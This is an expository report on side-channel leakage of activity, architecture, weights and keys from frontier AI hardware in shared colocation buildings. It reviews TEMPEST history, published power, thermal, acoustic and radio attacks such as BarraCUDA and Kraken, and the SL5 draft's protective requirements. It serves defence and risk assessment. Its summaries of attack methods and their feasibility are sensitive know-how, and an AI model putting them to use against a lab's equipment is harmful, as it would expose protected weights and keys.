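# Electromagnetic and Acoustic Leakage from Frontier AI Workloads in Shared Colocation Buildings

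## Emanations, inspectable space and rented data center space

Compromising emanations are unintentional signals from equipment that would reveal the information it is processing if someone intercepted and analysed them. Every computer emits radio waves from its circuits, noise and heat, and causes small changes in the current on its power cord. Most of these signals carry nothing useful, but some vary with the data or the work the machine is doing, and a person with the right receiver can sometimes infer that data or work from them. TEMPEST is the US government's name for the study and control of compromising emanations.

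Governments have dealt with this leakage since the 1940s, mostly in buildings they own or guard. An AI company that rents its space is in a weaker position because somebody else controls the building's wiring and other companies rent the next room. Its model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, may be worth a great deal to a competitor or a foreign state.

### How equipment leaks

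Bell Telephone engineers discovered the radio form of this leakage by accident during the Second World War. According to *TEMPEST*, a declassified history by the US National Security Agency, a researcher testing an encryption device noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory showed a spike each time the machine stepped, and that he could read the message from the spikes. The Army's Signal Corps doubted that anyone could do this in the field, so the engineers set up across the street from a Signal Corps cryptographic center in New York, about 80 feet (24 metres) away. They recorded signals for about an hour and, three or four hours later, had recovered about 75% of the plain text.

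A conducted emanation is a signal that leaves along a power line, cable, ground wire or pipe instead of through the air. In 1951 the CIA examined the same Bell device and reported reading plain text about a quarter of a mile down its signal line. Metal that was not installed to carry signals, such as a water pipe, an air duct or a cable sheath, can also pick up energy from nearby equipment and carry it out of the protected area. Engineers call such an object a fortuitous conductor. NSA gives ranges of half a mile or more through the air in some cases, and a mile or more along conductors. Those figures come from teletypewriters and electromechanical cipher machines, so they don't show how far emanations from a rack of modern processors would travel.

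Sound travels less well than electromagnetic emanations. NSA's analysts usually needed a microphone in the same room as the machine, because even a sheet of paper between a keyboard and the microphone tended to spoil the recording. Ordinary acoustic tile made their job easier by reducing echoes.

Heat is an even cruder signal. A server that draws more power gives off more heat, and *Ohm's Law in Data Centers* (Islam and Ren, 2018) describes how one tenant of a shared data center could use that heat to estimate how hard the other tenants' machines are working. The method responds slowly, works only in rooms with raised floors, and reveals only the level of activity, not the contents of files.

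Engineers who plan against emanations classify equipment and lines as RED if they carry unencrypted protected information, and BLACK if they carry only encrypted or unprotected information. The terms come from government work on national security information, but they apply easily to AI labs. A lab's accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models, are RED because they have to decrypt the weights before calculating with them. A fibre that carries encrypted traffic out of the building is BLACK, and so is the landlord's lighting circuit. Installers keep RED and BLACK apart so that a BLACK wire does not pick up a RED signal and carry it through the wall. Even for sites with plenty of controlled space around them, NSA's *RED/BLACK Installation Guidance* (1995) recommends half a metre to a metre between RED processors and BLACK signal lines that extend outside that space.

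### Why controlled distance comes first

Inspectable space is the three-dimensional space around equipment in which interception is impractical, or in which there is legal authority to find and remove it. This wording follows the current official definition, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reproduces in its glossary. Because the space is three-dimensional, the floors above and below matter as much as the car park.

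The preference for distance began as a matter of cost and convenience. Bell added shielding and filters to its leaking machine, but had to encase it almost completely to contain the signals. The casing trapped heat, made maintenance very hard and got in the way of the controls. The Signal Corps rejected the modified machine and advised commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across around their communications centers. In the early 1950s a new policy required American signals-intelligence stations to control 200 feet in every direction, run at least ten teletypewriters at once so that their signals masked one another, or get a waiver. NSA admits that the 200-foot figure was "quite arbitrary". Officials chose the largest zone they thought most stations could maintain, although they also believed that interception from that range would be extremely difficult with the instruments of the day.

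In open air, far enough from the source, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so a receiver at 100 metres collects about one twenty-fifth of what it would collect at 20 metres. Walls weaken the signal further. NSA's 1995 guidance relies on both effects, and recommends measuring how much a particular building weakens signals so that its occupants can use ordinary equipment "without the added expense of TEMPEST approved equipment or global shielding". It rates sites with under 20 metres of inspectable space as facility zone A, those with 20 to 100 metres as zone B, and those with over 100 metres as zone C. A site can also earn a rating if measurements show that signals are weakened by an equivalent amount. Within the US government, a specialist called a Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority reviews the facility and decides which countermeasures it needs.

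This saving depends on already having the land. An army base gets its 100 metres almost free, but a tenant in a city building would have to rent them as empty floor space. Many tenants occupy what NSA calls a common wall facility, which shares a building, wall, floor or ceiling with areas that cannot be inspected. The 1995 guidance says these facilities may need extra precautions. Distance through the air also does not weaken signals carried out by a pipe or cable that crosses the boundary.

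### Inside a colocation building

Colocation means renting space, power and cooling in someone else's data center for equipment the customer installs. Power arrives from the utility at high voltage, and a transformer steps it down. An automatic transfer switch selects the utility supply or, if that fails, the operator's generators. The current then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries carry the load until the generators start, and on to power distribution units, which split it into circuits for the racks. According to Islam and Ren, the operator manages everything upstream of the servers, and each tenant manages its own machines. Several tenants can draw on the same UPS, and sometimes on the same distribution unit, so they may share electrical conductors.

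Other routes run through the building alongside the power. Risers are vertical shafts that carry cables, power or pipes between floors, often for several tenants. Telecommunications companies connect their networks to one another and to the tenants in a meet-me room, and their cables usually enter the site through underground chambers. Ducts or loops of pipe connect the cooling plant to the halls, and where racks use liquid cooling, the pipes run up to the RED equipment. *Data Centre Security* (2022), British government guidance for owners, notes that the operator tends to control the building management system, which consists of the computers that run the ventilation, cooling and power.

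The people in the building are just as mixed. An operator often has few staff of its own on site, and they work alongside customers' engineers and the contractors who guard, clean and maintain the place. In a shared hall, a tenant may not know some of the people who walk past its racks. *Data centre security*, guidance for customers that Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) updated in 2023, includes a table rating how much control each type of customer has. A colocation customer gets "no" for three items that bear directly on emanations: who occupies the data hall, the operation of building services, and facilities management. The table treats colocation as a single category, which is too coarse for choosing a space, because a company that rents a whole hall decides who occupies it, though it seldom runs the chillers.

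In a cloud contract, the provider also owns the servers, and the customer pays to use them. NPSA therefore rates cloud customers as having even less control, with a "low" for location and a "no" for physical access. A cloud provider may itself be a tenant, in which case the AI lab has no contract with the landlord who controls the risers.

### Four kinds of rented space

Landlords lease space in very different quantities. Digital Realty, which owns and operates over 300 data centers, has offered everything from a single cabinet to much or all of a bare building with a power connection, according to Morningstar's *Digital Realty Trust Inc*. Four arrangements cover most of that range, and they can be usefully distinguished by what the tenant still shares.

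| Space | What encloses it | What the tenant typically shares |
|---|---|---|
| Cage | Mesh, inside a shared room | The room itself, including its air and sound; power distribution, cooling, risers, meet-me room and landlord staff |
| Private suite | Walls, beside other tenants | Walls, and often a floor or ceiling; the power and cooling plant, risers, meet-me room and landlord staff |
| Private hall | A whole data hall with one tenant | The building: adjoining halls and corridors, often the backup power and cooling plant, risers, meet-me room and landlord staff |
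| Dedicated building | A whole building with one tenant | Perhaps a campus: the substation, fibre routes, roads, neighbouring buildings and landlord staff |

These are typical cases, and a lease can improve on any of them, for instance by giving a suite its own UPS. The names can also mislead. "Private" means that entry to the suite is restricted, regardless of who is on the other side of the wall. *The data hall*, guidance from NPSA's predecessor, CPNI, describes cages as an extra layer of protection around racks in shared halls. Ordinary mesh cages protect the racks from hands and tools, but they leave the neighbours in the same room, which is where NSA's analysts wanted their microphones.

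### How frontier labs obtain capacity

Most developers of frontier AI do not own the chips they use to train and run their models, according to Epoch AI's dataset *AI Chip Owners*. Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus describes the alternatives in unusual detail. The company buys cloud capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). It has also begun a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which it leases the computing equipment while partners secure the land, power and buildings and manage the data centers. The chips go into "dedicated facilities", the first of which opened in 2026 (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

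The reported lease sizes fit whole buildings much better than suites. In June 2026, Austin Globe's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says* relayed a press report that Anthropic had signed more than a dozen preliminary leases in the United States totaling over a gigawatt, or roughly 80 megawatts each. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter article from Cape Fear Advisors, lists a 20-year lease of roughly 401 megawatts on one Kentucky campus. A lab in a dedicated building shares no walls with unknown tenants, but the landlord's or partner's staff still work inside, and there may be strangers elsewhere on the campus.

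AI developers that run their own data centers may still share them with other companies. SpaceX trains its Grok 5 model at a data center called Colossus II. In May 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic capacity there and at the original Colossus for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to the SpaceX prospectus quoted in Willison (2026). It is unclear from the quoted passage whether the two companies' work shares a hall. Anthropic knows who its neighbour is, but this offers little reassurance because the neighbour is both its landlord and a direct competitor.

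Under an ordinary cloud contract, the provider may put the customer's machines in its own building or in a leased hall with other tenants next door. The customer knows only what the contract obliges the provider to disclose.

Unknown tenants are most likely in smaller colocation spaces, where public evidence about frontier labs is also thinnest. Digital Realty (2026) reported record leasing in its category for deals of up to one megawatt in the first quarter of the year, along with its largest lease ever to a hyperscale customer (a giant cloud or internet company). The release does not show how many of the small deals, if any, were for frontier AI. A colocation company's name on a contract also does not prove that a space is shared, since these companies lease entire buildings too.

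### How much frontier computing sits in shared buildings

Probably only a minority of frontier AI workloads run in shared colocation buildings, though nobody seems to have measured the share. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) says that colocation accounts for more than 90% of public data centers worldwide and roughly a fifth of global computing capacity. Both figures cover computing of every kind, from payroll to video, so they could mislead if read as estimates for frontier AI. The paper also warns that an American company could be training its most advanced models one rack away from a Chinese tenant, but it documents no case of this.

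The largest frontier training runs are unlikely to take place in shared buildings because of their scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that, when the database launched, just 13 American data centers held about 15% of all the AI computing power delivered worldwide. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Sites of that size fill whole buildings or campuses, leaving little room for another tenant's cage. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, but this is weaker evidence because a company can own its chips and still rent the space that houses them.

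The AI workloads that remain in shared buildings are likely to run on smaller installations: machines that serve users in a particular city or country, overflow capacity, or a young company's first racks. Tenants turn to shared space because data center space is scarce. Shah and Feldman describe vacancies near zero for a third year, tenants who take whatever they can get, and landlords who rarely advertise who else is on the floor. These installations can carry a large share of the risk despite doing little of the computing, because a complete copy of a frontier model's weights fits in a few racks, even though training the model may take a campus.

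## What a neighbouring tenant could learn from an AI workload

A neighbour with a sensor might try to learn when and how hard an AI lab's machines are working, the architecture of the model they run, the cryptographic keys that protect it, and the weights themselves. The published evidence is much stronger for activity than for the rest. A tenant on the same power circuit can follow other tenants' electricity use closely. Researchers have also recovered model architectures and small numbers of weights, but nearly always with a probe on the circuit board or software on the victim's chip. No published work appears to have recovered weights or keys from a neighbouring rack.

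Most of this research assumes more access than a neighbour has. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) divides attackers into those with direct physical access to a device and those who work remotely, through software on a shared machine. A colocation tenant normally has neither kind of access, because the lab runs its own servers behind its own lock. But the neighbour has months close to the equipment, often on shared wiring and sometimes in shared air. It therefore helps to check what access the experimenters had before looking at what they recovered.

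### Activity in the colocation experiments

The experiments closest to a lab's situation come from Mohammad Islam, Shaolei Ren and colleagues, who gave their attacker little more than an ordinary colocation tenancy. Colocation operators commonly sell about 20% more power capacity than they have built, assuming that tenants will not all peak at once. A malicious tenant who knew when the others were near their peak could raise its own consumption then and overload the shared supply, risking a power cut. The researchers studied how well a tenant could identify those moments. They did not look for model data and recovered none.

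The most accurate method tested relied on the power line. Inside a server's power supply, a circuit switches on and off 40,000 to 100,000 times a second to keep the current in step with the mains voltage. This leaves a small ripple on the line, which grows as the server draws more power. Mains electricity alternates only 50 or 60 times a second, so the ripple is easy to separate from it. Measuring the overall voltage works badly by comparison, because the supply drifts by several volts on its own, while the tenants' combined load changes it by a few thousandths of a volt.

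Islam and Ren tested the method in a university server room, with 13 Dell servers divided among one attacker and three victims. All the servers drew power from one distribution unit, and the attacker needed only its own connection to that unit. The signal travels along the wire, so distance across the room matters little. Over 12 hours, estimates made with a laboratory oscilloscope correlated with the three victims' actual power use at 0.90, 0.97 and 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect match, with a delay of about one second. The attacker could also tell the victims apart, because different models of power supply switch at slightly different frequencies. In a simulated year based on these recordings, an attacker active no more than 10% of the time caught 64% of the opportunities for an overload, although half of its attempts failed.

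The prototype had a total capacity of only 1,250 watts, with power supplies rated at 350 or 495 watts. Servers that draw a kilowatt or more, as many AI servers do, may use two switching circuits in tandem, which spreads a weaker ripple over a wider band of frequencies. Islam and Ren expect their method to still work on such servers but did not test it. They also could not experiment in a large hall, where power arrives in three phases, so they simulated one by copying their recordings 50 times and adding 10% random variation. In the simulation, accuracy fell somewhat, and the attacker needed a rack in each of three groups of servers.

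Heat reveals a neighbour's activity more slowly and less precisely. *Exploiting a Thermal Side Channel for Power Attacks in Multi-Tenant Data Centers* (Islam, Ren and Wierman, 2017) measured how useful it would be to an attacker. The method requires a mathematical model of the room's airflow and a hall that does not keep hot and cold air apart, so that some of the exhaust drifts a few metres to other tenants' racks. In experiments based on recorded power traces, the attacker caught 54% of the opportunities to cause an overload, and 53% of its attempts succeeded.

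*Why Some Like It Loud* (Islam, Yang and colleagues, 2018) examines sound. A server's cooling fans speed up and get louder as it works harder. To use this noise, an attacker has to filter out the much louder air conditioning and then separate the sounds of many servers at different distances. In a working data center, an attacker with microphones among its own equipment detected 54% of the opportunities to attack, and 48% of its attempts succeeded.

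Karimi and Arab (2020), in *Machine Learning Based Framework for Estimation of Data Center Power*, later reanalysed fan recordings from this research. They trained a neural network to sort 20-second clips into four levels of power use. It picked the right level 97% of the time for a recording from a quiet laboratory, and 85% for one from a data center with the air conditioning running. They drew their training and test samples at random from the same six hours of sound, which probably inflates the accuracy. Identifying four levels of power use for one server also falls far short of tracking power use across a whole hall.

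Islam and Ren put the range of the thermal and acoustic methods at about 5 to 10 metres, with a delay of a minute or more while heat spreads or fans respond. Modern cooling is likely to shorten that range. Many newer halls contain their hot air, which weakens or removes the thermal signal, and liquid cooling leaves fewer fans to hear. The voltage method doesn't depend on escaping heat or fan noise, so an AI lab in a modern hall has more reason to take it seriously than the other two.

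### The rhythm of training and serving

An observer can learn more from the power use of an AI cluster than from that of most other computing. In a large training run, the accelerators all calculate at once and then pause to exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second, so electricity use rises and falls in step. According to *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), industry reports have documented these synchronised swings and ways of damping them.

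In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked whether an inspector could use this rhythm to find undeclared training runs. They simulated a power meter on a facility's own supply, taking at least two readings a second. With five minutes of readings, their method detected at least 96% of the training runs that operators had not tried to hide. It misclassified other work as training 1% of the time.

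A neighbour would have a harder job than this inspector. In the simulation, one workload used 90% of the AI power behind the meter, but the supply to a shared building also carries every other tenant's load. Kimpson and colleagues generated their power traces with a model because they had no measurements from a real cluster, and they warn that any load with a similar cycle would also set off the detector. Islam and Ren recorded voltage in one-second blocks, which are too coarse to show a one-second rhythm. Finer readings of the same ripple might show it, but neither group tested this.

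The difference in size also matters. Kimpson and colleagues modelled a single accelerator board with a peak draw of about 1,100 watts, nearly the entire capacity of Islam and Ren's 13-server prototype. Training may still be readable in a hall with thousands of these boards, because their power draw can rise and fall together. Suppose 10,000 accelerators each vary their power by one unit. If they vary independently, most of the changes cancel out and the total varies by about 100 units, the square root of 10,000. If they vary together, the total varies by 10,000 units. Kimpson and colleagues apply the square-root rule to independent servers that answer users' requests. By the same arithmetic, a synchronised training run would stand out more as it grew, unless the operator smoothed its power draw.

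Serving users produces a less regular signal. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) describes how GPUs, the most common type of accelerator, move between reading a prompt, which is intensive, writing the answer, which uses less power, and sitting idle. A site's total power demand depends on how these phases line up across many machines. A neighbour who could track that total would probably learn how busy the service was at different times of day, and might notice a launch or an outage.

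A sensor inside the server gives much finer results. Kimpson and colleagues cite an experiment by Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), who measured current in a GPU's power cables and distinguished training from both inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Their probe took readings roughly a million times faster than a typical facility meter. A tenant next door would have to break into the rack to attach such a probe.

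A record of a workload's activity could reveal when a training run began, how long it lasted and how often it stopped, which might help a competitor guess when a new model was due. Even a perfect record would not contain the model's weights.

### Model architecture

A model's architecture is the number, type and size of its layers. It is worth much less than the weights because a thief who knows it still has to train the model, but a competitor can learn from it which design a lab chose. The architecture leaks more readily than the weights because each kind of layer uses the chip differently, and an observer can sometimes recognise the sequence of layers without reading any of the numbers being processed.

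In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) recorded the power use and temperature of an Nvidia A40, a data-center GPU, while it ran various transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots. They took readings about seven times a second for two minutes. Software trained on those recordings identified a model's family with over 89% accuracy on average, and details such as the number of layers with 100% accuracy.

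The attacker in this experiment was using the same GPU as the victim. The readings came from Nvidia's own monitoring software, which an ordinary user of a shared chip could open without special privileges. A lab with exclusive use of its servers does not give neighbouring tenants that access. The attack also chose among publicly available or purpose-built models that the researchers had already recorded, and a competitor could not make sample recordings of an unreleased frontier model. Nvidia told the researchers that customers with sensitive workloads should have these readings switched off.

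Other experiments used radio emissions from small devices. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) combined electromagnetic and timing measurements to tell neural network architectures apart on an edge GPU, meaning one built into equipment such as a camera or a drone. Similar work exists for other accelerators. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025), which is about protecting edge tensor processing units, cites TPUXtract, a 2025 framework by Kurian and colleagues for extracting a model's structural settings. An attacker can often buy an edge device and take it apart at leisure, but can't do this with a server in a locked cage, which may also hold eight or more GPUs working on one model.

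One line of work comes closer to a neighbour's position by recording GPUs from a distance. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 experiment, Clairvoyance, in which Liang and colleagues used a GPU's radio emissions to infer the architecture of image-recognition networks at a distance and through obstacles. Horvath and colleagues recorded a desktop GPU, an Nvidia RTX 4090, with an antenna 25 centimetres or one metre away. The GPU was running Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. The recordings clearly showed the model producing each token (a word or part of a word), and showed that it took longer when it handled more requests at once.

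These recordings suggest that the broad outline of a computation can leak from a single GPU over a short distance. That distance is plausible in a shared building, where racks in adjoining cages may be within a metre or two of each other. But the test machine was one desktop computer, with its glass side panel removed for the closer measurement. In a data hall, metal cases and racks surround the GPUs, and thousands of other chips run at similar frequencies. No published measurement seems to show how much of the outline could be detected there.

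### Weights

To recover weights, an attacker has to detect how individual numbers affect a chip's emissions. The usual method is to predict, for each possible value of a weight, how one small step of the calculation would change the emissions, then compare these predictions with recordings of many runs. The prediction for the correct value should match best. The attacker needs to know the model's architecture, the inputs to each run, and how the chip divides up the work.

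Researchers had already used this approach on microcontrollers and reprogrammable chips, mostly at low clock speeds. GPUs are harder because they do many calculations at once. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) say in *BarraCUDA* that they were the first to extract weights from a GPU using physical emissions. They used two small Nvidia boards, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano, removed the heatsinks and held a probe against the circuit board. They also assumed the attacker had an identical board to practise on.

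On the Jetson Nano, the researchers recovered 9,564 of the millions of parameters in an image-recognition network, all from its first two layers. Collecting the recordings took 10 days, and aligning them took another day or two. Each weight then needed about six minutes of analysis, which would take around 40 days if done one weight at a time but is easy to divide among many processors. On the newer board, they recovered 316 parameters, all from the first layer. They could not afford the computing needed to extract the full network, but thought a well-funded company or state could. They also discussed extending the attack to data center GPUs, which would need more equipment and perhaps several probes per chip, but did not try it.

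The technique is improving. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues attacked the tensor cores, the parts of a modern GPU that perform most of the computation in large AI models. On a Jetson Orin Nano, they recovered all 288 weights in one layer of a tiny network. They needed an average of between 100,000 and 300,000 recordings per weight, whereas they report that BarraCUDA needed millions. They needed fewer because they combined evidence from parallel calculations. When a GPU multiplies the same weight by many inputs at once, each multiplication carries a little information about that weight. This suggests that parallelism on its own is not a dependable defence.

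Their experiment with the antenna and the RTX 4090 is more relevant to a colocation tenant. The researchers call it a far-field attack, but an antenna can be in the far field and still be on the same desk as the GPU. Engineers often place the start of the far field at a distance of 2*D*²/*λ*, where *D* is the width of the source and *λ* is the wavelength. For a chip 2.5 centimetres wide and a wavelength of about 12 centimetres, that distance is roughly one centimetre.

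The researchers targeted one weight in each of three parts of the model, recording from one metre away through glass. They assumed that the attacker already knew the other seven weights in each group of eight, which left 5,106 possible values for the unknown one. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first in one case, fifth in another and twelfth in the last. This is good evidence that information about weights reaches the antenna, but it is very far from stealing a model. Horvath and colleagues say that exploiting the leak "is not yet practical" and that metal shielding would stop it.

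As a rough extrapolation, moving the antenna from one metre to ten in open air would cut the received power to a hundredth. The number of recordings this kind of attack needs rises roughly in proportion as the signal weakens against the background noise, so two million recordings would become about 200 million to recover one weight when the attacker already knew the seven grouped with it. A better antenna would reduce the number, while walls and metal server cases would increase it.

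A frontier model in a data hall would also be harder to attack because it runs across many GPUs. Each chip holds only part of the model, and neighbouring chips emit signals at similar frequencies. This resembles the old American practice of running ten teletypewriters together to mask each one's message. The attacker would also need to know what inputs the model was processing. Anyone can send prompts to a public chatbot, but the operator mixes them with other customers' requests. Running many GPUs together is therefore likely to make individual weights harder to read, even though it may make a training run's overall rhythm easier to detect. However, nobody seems to have tested this in a real hall, and Kraken's results show that many calculations with the same weight can sometimes help an attacker.

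### Keys compared with weights

Cryptographic keys are the oldest target of this research. Attacks on smartcards date from the 1990s, and *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) describes how power measurement research focused mainly on secret keys before it spread to AI models and other targets. *Kraken*, by Horvath and colleagues, cites experiments from 2020 and 2021 in which Wang and colleagues attacked the AES encryption standard using far-field radio emissions. The colocation experiments did not look for keys. There is good reason to believe that keys can leak from hardware in general, but no direct evidence of how easily one would leak from a busy AI server to the next cage.

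Keys are attractive targets partly because an attacker can work on them in small pieces. A 256-bit key has 32 bytes, each with 256 possible values. Trying every complete key is hopeless, but if the emissions let the attacker test one byte at a time, there are only 32 × 256, or 8,192, possibilities to compare. The same method works on weights, as BarraCUDA showed, but a large model has hundreds of billions of them. Mohammadi and colleagues likewise contrast the short, fixed length of keys with the millions or billions of parameters in a neural network.

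One terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits. The table below shows how long a neighbour would take to receive that much data, a single key, or a 100-megabyte fine-tuning update at each of three rates. The rates are illustrative assumptions, and no experiment has shown that a neighbour could achieve them.

| Target | 1 bit per second | 1 kilobit per second | 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
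| 256-bit key | Under 5 minutes | About a quarter of a second | Under a thousandth of a second |
| 100-megabyte fine-tuning update | 25 years | 9 days | 13 minutes |
| 1 terabyte of weights | About 254,000 years | About 254 years | 93 days |

Colocation tenants typically sign yearly leases, according to the acoustic study by Islam and colleagues. A listener at one megabit per second could collect all the weights within a single lease, while one at a kilobit per second would collect only a small fraction of them. Even a kilobit per second is more than 20,000 times faster than BarraCUDA's analysis, which yielded one 16-bit weight every six minutes, or about 0.04 bits per second, using a probe on the board. At that rate, a terabyte would take nearly 6 million years. Spreading the analysis over many processors would greatly shorten that time, but the attacker would still have to capture a usable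 signal for every weight.

The table includes the fine-tuning update because an attacker can steal some models by taking much less data than others require. Many companies start with a public model and train a small set of additional weights, using a method called low-rank adaptation. Horvath and colleagues point out that an attacker who has the public model needs only the additional weights. A frontier lab's own model has no public version to start from, so the attacker would need all of its weights.

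Even these figures overstate what an attacker could learn, because they assume that emissions deliver data at a steady rate. A passive listener gets only what the equipment emits. Some weights may leave no detectable trace, others may appear only as part of a sum, and the listener can't make the machine repeat a missed calculation. A key is easier to capture in this respect, because a server may use the same one many thousands of times, giving the listener many chances to record it. Changing keys often would reduce those chances.

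If the attacker had planted malicious software on the lab's machines, the software could vary their activity to transmit chosen data, and the neighbour would only have to receive it. Kuhn and Anderson described hidden transmission through electromagnetic emanations in 1998. Even a very slow channel could carry an encryption key. To use the key, though, the attacker would also need a copy of the data it encrypts, for example from a stolen disk or a tapped fibre.

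## Which AI workloads need emanation protection

A workload needs emanation protection if its machines hold a valuable secret unencrypted and the lab expects someone to try to eavesdrop from nearby. Few workloads meet both conditions. The clearest candidates are servers that hold cryptographic keys and machines that run a frontier model with secret weights, but even their need for protection depends largely on whether the lab is trying to defend against a capable state. A company that keeps only its website and billing system in a colocation cage can usually ignore the problem.

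### Sorting workloads by what they expose

| Workload | Secrets present in unencrypted form | Case for emanation protection |
|---|---|---|
| Key servers | Keys that unlock weights, backups or network links | Strongest, and cheapest to act on because the machines are few |
| Training, fine-tuning or serving a secret frontier model | Weights, and the keys that decrypt them | Strong for a lab that means to withstand a capable state, otherwise weak |
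| Research clusters | Code, designs and experimental results, sometimes weights | Depends on the contents; nearby offices may matter more than the racks |
| Ordinary services | Business and customer data | Usually weak, if they have no network path to the secrets above |

A key server stores cryptographic keys and releases them to machines that need to unlock data. These keys are easier to capture than weights. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that draws on 21 experts, gives encryption keys as its example of what an attacker might infer from a machine's power use or electromagnetic emissions, and says today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against this. A lab may need only a few key servers, so it can afford to put them in a much better protected room than it could rent for a whole cluster.

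That still leaves some keys in the cluster. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) recommends accelerators that receive encrypted data and decrypt it only inside the chip, so the chip must also hold a key. Methods exist for computing on data without decrypting it, but they slow the work down, according to *Background on TEMPEST* (Jaikaran and Benson, 2026), a Congressional Research Service memo for Senator Ron Wyden.

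Thiergart and colleagues list four activities that need direct access to weights: training, inference, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings). Protecting only training would be a mistake, because every site that serves a model holds a copy of its weights, and small serving sites are more likely than giant training runs to be in a shared building. The need for protection also depends on the model. If a lab has already published the weights, a neighbour can download them and has no reason to recover them from emanations, but customers' prompts still pass through the machine in readable form.

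Research clusters are harder to classify. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes how a lab's technical know-how is spread across its code, documents, experimental systems and staff, and how a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. Listening to racks is probably an inefficient way to collect that know-how. Offices are a better-documented target. Jaikaran and Benson cite researchers who recovered keystrokes from keyboards' electromagnetic emanations in 2009 and screen contents from display cables in 2020. A lab that rents a staff room beside its data hall should therefore assess that room too.

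Ordinary services seldom justify spending on emanation protection, but the lab has to check what they connect to. Under the SL5 draft, any system with network access to protected information belongs inside the protected area, whatever its function, so a billing server on the same network as the weights would have to be inside it.

### What the SL5 draft requires

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI labs, government specialists and data center operators, published version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026. Of the main documents, it is the only one that sets emanation requirements for AI labs. The standard is meant to counter an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. Its main use case is a lab close to fully automating its own AI research. It does not cover labs that only want to keep out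 criminals and ordinary competitors.

The draft sets two levels of protection. The lower one applies to every Red Zone, an area where equipment may process or store protected information. The term is broader than RED equipment because it covers whole rooms. A Red Zone needs radio-frequency shielding, plus dedicated power conditioning to prevent power-line analysis. All its equipment must use wired connections. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier that also blocks sound, which rules out an ordinary mesh cage.

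The higher level applies to Weight Enclaves, the isolated systems with direct access to "covered" models, which are those that pass a capability threshold set by the lab. Weight Enclaves need the Red Zone measures plus shielded rack enclosures that meet NSA specification 94-106. Each enclave must sit within one facility, though the wider network can span several.

The public evidence supports some of these requirements better than others. Power conditioning addresses the best-documented leak between tenants, the ripple on a shared power line, but that ripple reveals activity, not weights. Shielded racks protect against an attacker recovering weights or keys from radio emissions, which no published experiment has achieved from a neighbouring rack. Thiergart and colleagues cite no measurements of leakage from AI hardware, so their requirements are better read as a precaution against an exceptionally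 capable state than as a response to a demonstrated attack.

The draft also leaves open most of the details that a tenant would need to write into a lease. An appendix lists these questions as unresolved:

- which TEMPEST zone a Red Zone should meet;
- whether shielded racks need the full NSA specification or a reduced one;
- whether to separate Weight Enclaves by rack, room or building;
- how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones share;
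- whether a lab's certification of its own site gives meaningful assurance.

The answers could greatly change the cost. If separation by rack is enough, a lab might be able to meet the standard in part of a rented hall, but if the standard requires a separate building, labs can't run covered models in shared colocation buildings. A site also needs far more inspectable space or measured attenuation to rate as zone C than as zone A. Two labs could therefore both claim to follow version 0.1 while having very different protections.

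The certification question is just as important for whoever approves the space. The draft makes the lab's chief security officer or site security manager the accrediting authority, whereas a Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority would review a government facility. The main TEMPEST document that Thiergart and colleagues cite is also an odd choice for a building. Its title refers to laboratory test requirements, and their reference list omits NSA's 1995 installation guidance, which contains the facility zones.

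The task force seems to have done more work on these questions since March. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop held by NIST (2026) lists a talk by Luis Cosio, who co-wrote the draft, on "AI705", a set of additions (an "overlay") to ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for secure rooms. AI705 covers emanation protection for frontier AI data centers. Neither its text nor a later version of the SL5 standard appears to be public, so anyone signing a lease should ask the task force for the current draft.

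### What other guidance leaves out

Most security certificates a landlord can show provide little information about emanations. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) surveyed the most widely used standards, including ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, and concluded that data center standards rarely recommend sufficient emanation controls outside classified settings. The survey covers only single-owner, single-tenant sites used to train frontier models. A shared building has the same gap and also has unknown neighbours.

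NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, includes one on emanations. As quoted in the SL5 draft, it requires an organisation to follow national emissions policy according to the category or classification of its information. A government agency can apply this directly, but a private lab's weights normally have no government classification, so the lab has to decide for itself how much protection they need.

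NIST's newer work is specific to AI but does not yet cover the building. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), the July draft of SP 800-239, covers the computing environment: access, management, computation and storage. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, the systems that run power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel to "a correlative initiative", so a lab could follow all of its advice without learning anything about neighboring tenants. After the introduction, the draft uses "AI data center" to mean only the computing environment, which could mislead a hurried reader.

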